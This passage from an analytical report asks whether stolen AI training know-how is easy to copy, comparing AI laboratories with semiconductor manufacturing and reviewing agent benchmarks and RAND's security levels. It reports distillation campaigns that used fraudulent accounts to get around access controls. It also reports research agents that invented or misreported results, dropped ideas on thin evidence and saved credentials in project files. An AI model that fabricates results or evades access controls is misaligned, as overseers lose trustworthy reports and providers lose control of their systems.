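| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

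The smallest student model gets most of R1's score on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, but less than half of R1's score on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Someone who looked only at the MATH results would conclude that the copying had almost succeeded.

Distillation needs little data by the field's standards. Epoch AI says about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. It thinks distillation could let a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One piece of its evidence is Olmo 3, which came close to Alibaba's comparable model with a sixth of the tokens. Ai2's training process included distillation, so part of that success came from other models. This makes Olmo 3 weaker evidence than it first appears that an open team can manage without private know-how.

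In February 2026 American companies accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale and against their rules. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access controls to harvest outputs automatically. In April the White House's science office accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

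None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when the technology news site TechInformed reported Anthropic's allegations. DeepSeek has said that V3 took in OpenAI text from public web pages during pretraining, but this does not address the American companies' accusation that DeepSeek deliberately collected their models' answers.

American companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden. He said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

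The policy journal Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is plausible, but the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributed. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its logs, but it cannot see what the other companies did with the answers or how good their models would have been without them. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation. The numbers are at least large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what it takes to distil R1.

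The ByteDance team's result also bears on the dispute over whether DeepSeek trained R1 on ChatGPT's outputs. The team got reinforcement learning to work on a model from Alibaba rather than DeepSeek, using questions from the web and competition sites whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek's account of its method is therefore credible whether or not it also used ChatGPT's outputs. The result doesn't rule out that it did, because Alibaba's model may also have learned from OpenAI's text on the web, and because R1 went through several stages of training that the ByteDance team did not attempt.

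Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the teacher. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower still has to build training environments and learn to run them, or collect more of the teacher's answers when the next model appears. The teacher's owner can withhold those answers by selling its best model only to chosen customers.

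### How long it takes to close a gap

A follower needs time to train a model even if it knows exactly what to do. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory with little compute that learns every method in a rival's model on the day the model is released. If the laboratory's training run takes three months, it will be at least three months behind, and the rival will have made further progress. With a three-month training run, a four-month lag leaves about a month for working out the method, debugging it and choosing the data, and a six-month lag leaves about three months.

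Followers rarely start from nothing when a method is released, which could explain a lag of only a month even if know-how is as hard to acquire as it was in the laser and bomb cases. DeepSeek already had GRPO and a pretrained model when it set out to match o1, so it could skip the longest stage of training. Followers have also spent years running large training jobs, which taught them most of the know-how they need, because most of it is the same for every method. The short lag is therefore evidence about a few experienced laboratories with thousands of chips. A government or company that had never trained a large model would probably take much longer.

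Experienced followers still have to experiment. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If public information and leaks had given them complete recipes, they would have needed fewer experiments. Much of what they lack may resemble what the ByteDance team lacked: settings, diagnoses and small corrections that the leader has already written down. Stolen files could supply these much faster than experiments do.

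The lag also starts too late to measure what theft could save, because Epoch counts from a model's release and the leader must have had the method before then. Suppose a laboratory finds a method nine months before it releases a model that uses it, and rivals match the model four months after the release. The laboratory has had the method to itself for 13 months, and a spy who took it at the start could have saved a rival up to that long, less the time needed to make it work. During the first nine months, rivals have no released model to study, so they depend on a leak or on finding the method themselves.

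## The comparison with semiconductor manufacturing

The evidence from AI covers only a few years and mostly concerns experienced teams. Chipmaking has a much longer record of what happens when companies copy their own factories, obtain a rival's documents or hire its engineers.

A chip design is a set of files that specify where every transistor and wire goes. Nvidia, whose chips train many of the largest AI models, owns no chip factories and sends its designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The manufacturer has its own documents for making the chip, which takes about a thousand steps. Machines coat a silicon wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material, clean the wafer and repeat the cycle for the next layer. The recipe for each step lists settings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow.

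Someone who stole both sets of documents would still need a factory, the machines, very pure materials and trained staff. Even a company that has all of these can get bad results, because conditions nobody thought to put in the recipe can affect the chips. As circuits shrank, engineers at the US chipmaker Intel found that barometric pressure and rinse water temperature had begun to matter. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect.

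### Yield

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die (the piece of silicon that becomes one chip) and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, each die gets A × D of them on average, and exp(−A × D) is the chance that a die gets none.

The largest AI chips have dies of about 8 square centimetres. A factory with 0.5 defects per square centimetre averages four defects on each such die, so its yield is exp(−4), or 1.8%. A factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%. About 65 of these dies fit on a standard wafer, so the first factory gets about one good chip per wafer and the second gets 29, though both may be following the same design and list of steps. The gap is much smaller for a die of one square centimetre, with yields of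 61% and 90%. Real yields are better than this formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, and designers can include spare circuits so that a chip still works with a few defects.

Yield also depends on how reliable each step is. If a chip has the same chance of surviving every step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is that number multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

| Chance of surviving one step | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
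|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Even a specialist can underestimate how steep these losses are. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024, Jon Y, who covers the chip industry on his YouTube channel Asianometry, said that a yield of 98% or 99% at each of 1,000 steps would give an overall yield of 40%. The overall yield would actually be almost zero, and reaching 40% requires about 99.9% at each step.

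Factories reach such reliability through yield learning, in which engineers examine the chips that fail, trace the causes and adjust the process. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output may be defective, but with experience the figure can fall below 10%. Intel (1998) reported die yields of 40% in 1975 and 85% in 1997, even though the area of a chip had grown from 30 to 150 square millimetres. By the simple formula, defects fell from about 3.1 to 0.11 per square centimetre, a 28-fold reduction.

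### How much chipmakers learn from each other

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured this kind of learning for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, using quarterly data on 32 companies and seven chip generations from 1974 to 1992. On average, a company's costs fell by 20% each time its accumulated experience doubled, so three doublings cut costs roughly in half.

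They also estimated how much of a company's experience came from other companies' production. Making one more chip taught a company about three times as much as a rival's making one more. The rival's location made no clear difference. Roughly, then,

experience = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

Suppose a company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world has made 90 million. The company has the equivalent of 10 + 27 = 37 million chips of experience, most of it from others. A newcomer would start with the equivalent of 30 million, and at a learning rate of 20% its costs would be only about 7% higher than the company's.

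That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that know-how stays inside a company, but there are reasons not to take it literally. Every company in the data had made and sold memory chips, so the sample leaves out any that tried and failed. The model also includes a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each company, which could cover much of what a newcomer lacks. Irwin and Klenow had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They could not tell how the knowledge spread, but suggested joint ventures and engineers who changed jobs or traded information.

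Some of what looks like copying may have been independent discovery. When American chipmakers set up a research consortium, Sematech, in the 1980s, they had to decide what they could safely tell each other. An Intel manager later wrote that one lesson was "everyones secrets were the same". The secrecy had made more work for their equipment suppliers, because each customer gave its own instructions.

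Production experience also went out of date. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped with the next in only two of the seven generations, and the effect was small. Someone who stole everything a factory had learned about its current chip might therefore have to learn a lot again for the next one.

Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that companies learned when engineers deliberately worked on improving yields, not automatically as production volume grew. Some of what they learned while developing a process applied only at the development site, so a company lost part of its own knowledge when it moved the process to a production factory. Companies did better if the two sites were close together and had the same equipment. Introducing a new process also slowed learning on older ones,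 because engineers had to stop working on the older processes to debug the new one.

### Copying a factory exactly

Whenever Intel moved one of its own new processes from development into production, yields dropped and then slowly recovered, in a curve so predictable that staff called it the "Intel U". Engineers made the drop worse by improving the process during the move, for example by switching to a newer machine. For one generation of chips in the late 1980s and early 1990s, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original yields.

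Intel's answer was a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Anything that might affect the process had to be the same at every site unless that was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming advantage. Intel copied the equipment, the suppliers, the plumbing, the clean room and the training. When engineers asked whether they could use a different pump with fewer bends in its pipe, as long as the pressure was the same, Intel said no. Its reason was that they might get the same result under ideal conditions, but only an identical pipe would guarantee it under all conditions.

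Engineers, who had been trained to improve things, disliked the policy. In a talk, an Intel executive recalled that the 21 people at one meeting asked to vote on it. He agreed but told them, "I have 22 votes" (transcript published by STVP, Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, 2024). He compared the policy's result to McDonald's fries, which taste the same everywhere.

Intel compared the new factory with the old one at four levels: what went into each machine, the result of each step, small test circuits and finished chips. If something did not match, engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by changing another setting, which might disturb something they weren't measuring. In one case they found a subtle fault in the chips' metal wiring. Because nearly everything else was identical, there were only two possible causes, and within a week they traced the fault to a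 typing error in a recipe. Intel estimated that finding the error would otherwise have taken many weeks.

According to Intel, two new factories matched the yields of the development line from the start, and later factories did so routinely. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that people can transfer a process that nobody fully understands. Intel's engineers did not need to know why the bends in a pipe mattered, as long as they copied them. Collins's laser builders did not copy in this way, so they could miss details that mattered but seemed insignificant.

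Copying on this scale required the owner's cooperation. Engineers from both factories inspected each other's lines, worked from the same documents and introduced every later change at both sites. A thief could steal the documents but could not inspect the lines, and suppliers might refuse to sell the thief the same machines. Intel told its staff not to use the method when developing a new process, because development requires changing things.

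When TSMC built its first advanced factory in the United States, in Arizona, it sent hundreds of new American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more, and brought experienced Taiwanese staff to Arizona. In 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled in installing the equipment. The factory started production at the end of 2024, and TSMC said its yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC already owned the recipes and wanted the transfer to succeed, but it still needed this exchange of staff.

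### What happened when engineers changed sides

The best-known case is Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's most senior researchers. He left in 2009, according to CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung*. On the podcast, Jon Y said that Liang had lost a contest to become head of research, went to Samsung and took a group of TSMC's engineers with him. He persuaded Samsung to abandon its step-by-step plans and aim straight for the most advanced chips. Samsung then won back a large part of Apple's business. TSMC responded by running its research around the clock for a year or two, with a night shift known as the Nightingale Army, and overtook Samsung again.

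TSMC also sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets, as TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reported. Accounts differ on whether the court found that he had already passed secrets on. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* said the court did, citing outside experts' comparison of the two companies' processes for FinFETs, transistors whose raised fin reduces current leakage. CIO described the leak only as an allegation.

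In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That October, Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that he was expected to help SMIC begin making FinFETs, which Samsung and TSMC were already producing for Apple in 2015. Jon Y and Dylan Patel agreed that SMIC caught up quickly after he arrived.

SMIC had been hiring from TSMC for much longer. Its founder, Richard Chang, had worked at TSMC and brought many Taiwanese engineers with him. TSMC sued SMIC in 2006, alleging that it had copied stolen documents "word for word...and even typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled during the trial in 2009. If the allegation was true, SMIC had both the documents and people who knew how to use them. But the documents concerned chips of the early 2000s, and they did not keep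 SMIC level with TSMC in later generations. That fits Irwin and Klenow's finding that production knowledge does not carry over well between generations of chips.

These cases show that hiring can help a company that already has factories. They do not show how much of the benefit came from skill, because a senior researcher also knows recipes, the results of failed experiments and the names of colleagues worth hiring. Liang may have contributed most by telling his new employers which steps they could skip. Hiring also did not remove every obstacle. In October 2024 Patel said that SMIC still had poor yields on its 7-nanometre chips, partly because the process was new and partly because the company lacked the best machines for printing circuits.

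In more recent cases, too, the alleged recipients already had much of the expertise needed to use the secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two others over secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. The engineer had joined the local arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors alleged that he wanted to help its etching machines qualify for TSMC's production lines. Unlike most companies, a toolmaker could use such information directly. In November 2025 TSMC sued a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, saying that he would probably pass on its secrets. Intel denied having them.

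### The Chinese EUV prototype

The machines that SMIC lacks use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. It charges about $250 million for each one and has never sold one to a customer in China. Patel said Chinese hackers had been attacking ASML for more than five years, and he thought they already had its files. He thought China had not built a machine because the machines are so difficult to make.

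China has a prototype EUV machine, which former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December. The government's target for producing chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account relies mainly on two anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

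The sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the engineers from ASML. Recruiters focused on recently retired staff born in China. Signing bonuses in China's wider drive to recruit chip specialists started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. The project also used parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand dealers.

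Stolen or purchased knowledge helped less with the optics. ASML's machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that each take the German company Zeiss months to make. Reuters reported that the Chinese team had struggled to obtain comparable optics. A Chinese research institute found a way to get the prototype working, but the optics still needed a lot of improvement. The prototype also nearly fills a factory floor, and the team had failed to get it down to the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus.

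The project is also recording manual skill. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components from ASML's machines while a camera at each desk films them. They receive a bonus when they succeed. The recordings could help later workers repeat an assembly, but they would not show how to polish a mirror that the team has never managed to make.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. If the Chinese project makes chips in 2030, it will have taken five years. That difference overstates how much time the engineers saved, because getting some chips from a prototype is much easier than selling a machine that runs reliably in a factory. The Chinese team also has parts from working machines and knows that the technology works. Even so, the case is evidence that people and equipment can shorten the work by years.

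### How AI differs

On the podcast, the host asked Patel and Jon Y which megabyte of information a country trying to catch up in AI should steal first. Patel thought China could get factory recipes by hiring TSMC's staff, who were not especially well paid. He agreed that AI laboratories had many secrets, but asked how many of them Chinese companies already knew and had not used.

Patel and Jon Y thought AI was much easier to learn than chipmaking. Jon Y said information about chips had hardly moved between countries since the 1970s. Someone in the industry had told him that masters passed knowledge of etching to apprentices, and that the United States lost it when the apprentices stopped coming. Patel said nearly all the best AI work was public until about the beginning of 2023, and companies outside the leading laboratories still published innovations. He described a researcher whom Google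 hired after noticing the work he did at night while he was a management consultant. Patel said this could not happen in chipmaking, where a job at a toolmaker requires at least a master's degree.

One exceptional recruit does not show what most people could do, and in October 2024 OpenAI had just withheld the method behind o1. But there is a practical reason why outsiders can learn AI more easily, which is that they can practise on rented computers, while nobody can practise chipmaking without a factory. The two activities differ in several other ways that affect theft:

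| | Chip factory | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Time to see the result of a trial | About three months for a finished wafer, less for a single step | Hours or days for a small model, months for the largest |
| Cost of a trial | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | From a few dollars to the cost of a full training run |
| Physical variation | Air, water, pipes and materials can all change the result | Small on the same type of chip, apart from faults |
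| Dependence on toolmakers | Very high, with only one supplier of EUV machines | High for chips, low for software |
| Whether the process is a file | Only the settings and instructions | Nearly all of it |

An experiment can cost far more in chipmaking than in AI. Intel said in 1998 that one experiment in a working factory could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hugging Face used 161,280 chip-hours for all the experiments and debugging behind SmolLM3. That comes to about $347,000 at $2.15 an hour, the price Patel quoted for renting Nvidia's H100 chips for six months in 2024. For roughly the price of one factory experiment, Hugging Face could run more than 100 experiments and track down several faults. A rival that has a stolen method but not the know-how can therefore afford many more attempts in AI than in chipmaking.

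Mistakes are also easier to undo in AI. An error at step 700 of chipmaking usually ruins the wafer and wastes the previous 699 steps. When a training run goes wrong, engineers can go back to a checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 stages, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. If engineers notice each failure and repeat the stage, they will run about 1,001 stages in total. A chip factory with 1,000 steps and the same failure rate would have a yield of about 37%. The team behind OPT-175B restarted more than 100 times and still finished its model. But checkpoints only help with faults that someone notices in time. Hugging Face found the fault in SmolLM3's starting values after a trillion tokens, and by then every checkpoint contained it.

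The largest difference is in what a thief can copy. A factory's recipe is also a file, but it controls machines and produces the same result only when they are in the same condition. In AI, the code, settings and data are most of the process. A thief who takes all of them and runs them on the same kind of chips can copy even the details that nobody can explain within a few hours. Intel needed years of planning to do that in its factories. The thief's copy would include SmolLM3's random seeds, whether or not the thief knew that they mattered. As an example of how directly software can move between companies, Patel said that early Huawei routers contained code from the American company Cisco.

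Someone who steals an AI model's weights may also be able to skip the production process altogether, because they can make any number of perfect copies. Stealing a finished chip from TSMC gives the thief only one chip, and studying it will not reveal how to make more at a good yield.

Because of these differences, the history of chipmaking is a poor reason to be relaxed about stolen AI files. ASML's files may have been of limited use without its engineers and Zeiss's mirrors, but a complete set of training code, settings and data could greatly help a laboratory that already has enough chips and people who have trained large models.

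### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is closest for the largest training runs. They take months and cost too much to repeat often, so a laboratory, like a chip factory with a new process, gets few chances to learn. Small experiments can't fully replace that experience, because some faults appear only at full scale. An engineer who has seen a large run fail in a particular way may be able to keep the next one from failing the same way, and there may be very few such engineers.

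Debugging works similarly in both industries. Intel could compare a new factory with the original, and Hugging Face could compare SmolLM3 with an earlier model. In both cases, a reliable point of comparison helped more than a general understanding of the process. A thief who takes the final version of a method without the experimental records lacks that point of comparison.

Adopting a stolen method also takes up engineers' time. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process drew staff away from improving the old ones, even within the same company. A laboratory that adopts a rival's method has to stop some of its own work to integrate and debug the method. The laboratory may be worse off if the method saves 10% of its compute but delays a better project by several months.

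Different hardware can also bring back much of the difficulty that software removes. Patel said that the best model design depends on the chips and the network connecting them, and that a model designed for Google's chips would differ from one that OpenAI designed for Nvidia's. A Chinese laboratory that stole code written for Nvidia's chips but had only Huawei's would have to rewrite parts of the code and find new settings. Like an Intel engineer who installed a different pump, it would then have to work out whether any bad result came from the method or from its own changes.

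## Whether AI agents make know-how copyable

A laboratory that steals a method usually has to adapt the code, find new settings and trace faults. This work used to require experienced engineers, but AI agents can now do part of it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next, without a person directing each step. If agents can turn a description into a working method, a thief needs fewer experienced people, and the need for know-how protects the owner less.

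The effect on secrecy also depends on how good agents are at discovering methods. Suppose a rival needs eight months to discover a method and another ten to make it work, while a practised team could repeat the job in one month. A stolen recipe saves the rival eight of the 17 months that separate it from the practised team, so S, the share of the learning that the recipe replaces, is 8/17, or about half. If agents cut the engineering from ten months to two, the theft still saves eight months, but the gap is now only nine months, so S rises to 8/9. If agents also cut discovery from eight months to two, the theft saves only two months. Recipes are therefore most worth stealing when agents are good at engineering but poor at discovery.

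### Reproducing papers from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents received each paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. They could search the web but not use the authors' code, and they had up to 12 hours and one graphics chip. The researchers then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine. They had worked with an author of each paper to divide the 20 reproductions into 8,316 pass-or-fail items, such as whether a piece of code looked correct, whether it ran, and whether the results matched the paper. A language model graded the agents' work on these items.

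The best agent in the main test used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. The researchers also recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but it mostly stopped improving after an hour, and the humans overtook it after a day. o1 was better at writing plausible code than at getting the published results. When the researchers marked only the code and did not run it, o1 scored 43.4% on the full set of papers, compared with 24.4% in the full test.

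The human score also suggests that a paper is an incomplete recipe, since specialists who had the authors' clarifications still scored below 50% after 48 hours. A thief with only the paper would not have those clarifications. But a thief who copied a laboratory's files would have the original code, which PaperBench did not allow participants to use.

These scores are from early 2025, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to what a newer one can do. The top score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. Progress on PaperBench looks slower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average of 33.7% for its best agent and about 29% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because a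 newer model did the marking. The best agent scored 11 points more than simpler agents using the same underlying model, so part of the improvement came from organising the work better.

### Reproducing faster training

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next, sometimes with a hint about what the next contestant had changed. Its score was the share of the speed-up it recovered:

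(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent reached nine, it scored 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best when it had hints. Its average scores varied with how the researchers organised its attempts:

| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Description in prose | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the code) | 40–43% |
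| All three | 24–46% |

A prose description helped o3-mini little, while pseudocode at least doubled its score. This weakens the argument that a conversation is enough to leak a method, at least to a thief who relies on agents like these. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

The agents also did badly when they had to build on their own earlier work. When o3-mini started from its own code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. A thief who collects a series of improvements may have the same trouble if each one depends on the previous one working properly.

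Newer agents are much better at this kind of engineering. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two weeks on another version of the contest. The aim was to use as few training steps as possible, and the agents could change only the optimiser and some settings. They made about 10,000 runs and got the count down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. They used about 14,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Hugging Face used on experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, though the contest model was far smaller.

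The company then tested 18 models in 153 runs, some of which lasted more than a week. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the results, lists a starting point of 3,290 steps and a claimed human record of 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, it had only got down to 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so unlike o1 in 2025, it kept improving for days. Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap. Because Kimi K3 is an open model, a thief could run it without depending on an American company.

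Plushcap adds that the leading models mostly found known techniques rather than new ones. This is a weakness in research but not in copying, which only requires making a known technique work. A team at Prime Intellect used its agents in much this way. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, said that when human contestants overtook the agents, the team gave the agents the new human records and told them to improve on those records, which they did.

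Anthropic and OpenAI also test how well their models speed up training, but the tests are small and the companies report their own results. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test involves optimising a model on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and OpenAI's uses one AI chip for less than a day. Even Prime Intellect's runs used only eight chips each. None of these tests covers the faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together, where a frontier laboratory's know-how may be hardest to replace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) stated that no GPT-5.6 model had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

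### Engineering without good judgement

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, summer 2026) separates engineering from the rest of research more clearly. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but not the methods or findings. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and more money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

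The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

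The research itself was poor. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped before spending half of their model budget. After a few detectors failed, one agent concluded in its paper that no such detector could exist.

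Rerunning that question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The sample is still only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely soon. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

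If these results hold more widely, agents are close to the point where a stolen recipe is most valuable, because they can do much of the engineering but little of the discovery. A thief with the recipe can skip deciding what to try and when to give up, which the agents did worst.

Copying still takes some judgement. The ByteDance team that followed DeepSeek's paper first got 30% instead of 47% and had to work out why. An agent that abandons ideas after one weak test might conclude that a stolen method doesn't work. But a thief who knows that the method worked for its owner can tell the agent to keep looking for the fault. None of these studies tested whether that instruction would be enough.

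### Where the skill is manual

Work in a biology laboratory is a useful contrast because it depends partly on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time. Nobody taught either group the techniques, but participants could try each task as often as they liked.

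Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly harmful) to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show how to handle cells better than text can.

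So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some failures also came from wrong information rather than a lack of manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. Growing cells was fairly easy to learn, though the researchers had expected it to be difficult without a teacher. In the internet-only group, 55% managed it, as did 69% of those with language models. Some skills that experts consider tacit may need only a video and enough practice.

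Language models helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that they raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. AI development is more like these tasks, because nearly all the work happens on computers and an agent can do it directly instead of explaining it to a novice. The laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence that know-how will protect AI methods. The trial is also dated, since it ran from June to August 2025 and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks.

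### Logs and weights as carriers of know-how

Agents may also put know-how into a form that someone can steal. A researcher who drops an idea may never write down why, but an agent's commands and results can be saved automatically. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept research logs and wrote a script to reproduce every result. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* is a public archive of raw records from its agents' work on the speedrun. Such records can grow quickly. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that agents run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, completed 700 experiments in two days.

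We infer that frontier laboratories keep similar logs of their most valuable work and that a rival could use them. If so, a thief could obtain the list of failed ideas that Ankura says companies rarely write down. The thief's own agents could search the records of 10,000 experiments, which are too many for a person to read quickly.

The logs could also be misleading, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected ideas on thin evidence, and their lists of failures may include ideas that would have worked. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, although the agent in charge caught each one. Logs can also expose credentials as well as research. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files.

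Model weights could carry know-how too. A laboratory might train a model on its own code, experiment logs and internal discussions to make it better at the laboratory's work. Someone who stole the weights would then have a model that could explain some of the laboratory's methods and help apply them. The thief could also copy the model any number of times, which a rival could not do with a researcher hired from the laboratory.

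This is also an inference from indirect evidence. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might score too well on PaperBench because they had absorbed the papers' public code during training. Models could absorb private code in the same way. But Zhao and colleagues thought their models might have been trained on some of the speedrun records, and the models still could not reproduce them reliably. Training a model on internal documents would therefore not guarantee that it could use what was in them.

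Training on internal work would strengthen RAND's point that guarding methods requires guarding weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say a company might reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its methods. But if the agents' logs are guarded only as strictly as the methods, a thief could get much of the know-how from them without stealing the weights.

An internal assistant could reveal restricted material even if nobody steals anything. RAND's central principle for protecting methods is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person sees only the part their job requires. An assistant that can search every team's documents could reveal one team's secrets to another by answering an ordinary question too fully. A company can prevent this by letting the assistant search only the documents that the person asking is allowed to read. That does not work for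 anything the model learned in training, because everyone uses the same weights.

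## Protecting methods inside a laboratory

RAND's framework for guarding methods builds on its 2024 report about guarding model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the new framework in July 2026, but much of the expert opinion behind it comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed separately. RAND also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts.

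The experts judged whether attackers of a given strength could use each route to a secret, and whether defences could block it. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strong. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but they are not there, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of the rankings were.

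### Five attackers and five levels

The framework has five classes of attacker, which differ in people, time and money, and five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker of the same number:

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on important computers, test models kept off the public internet | Very small |
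| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, sharing by need to know | Small |
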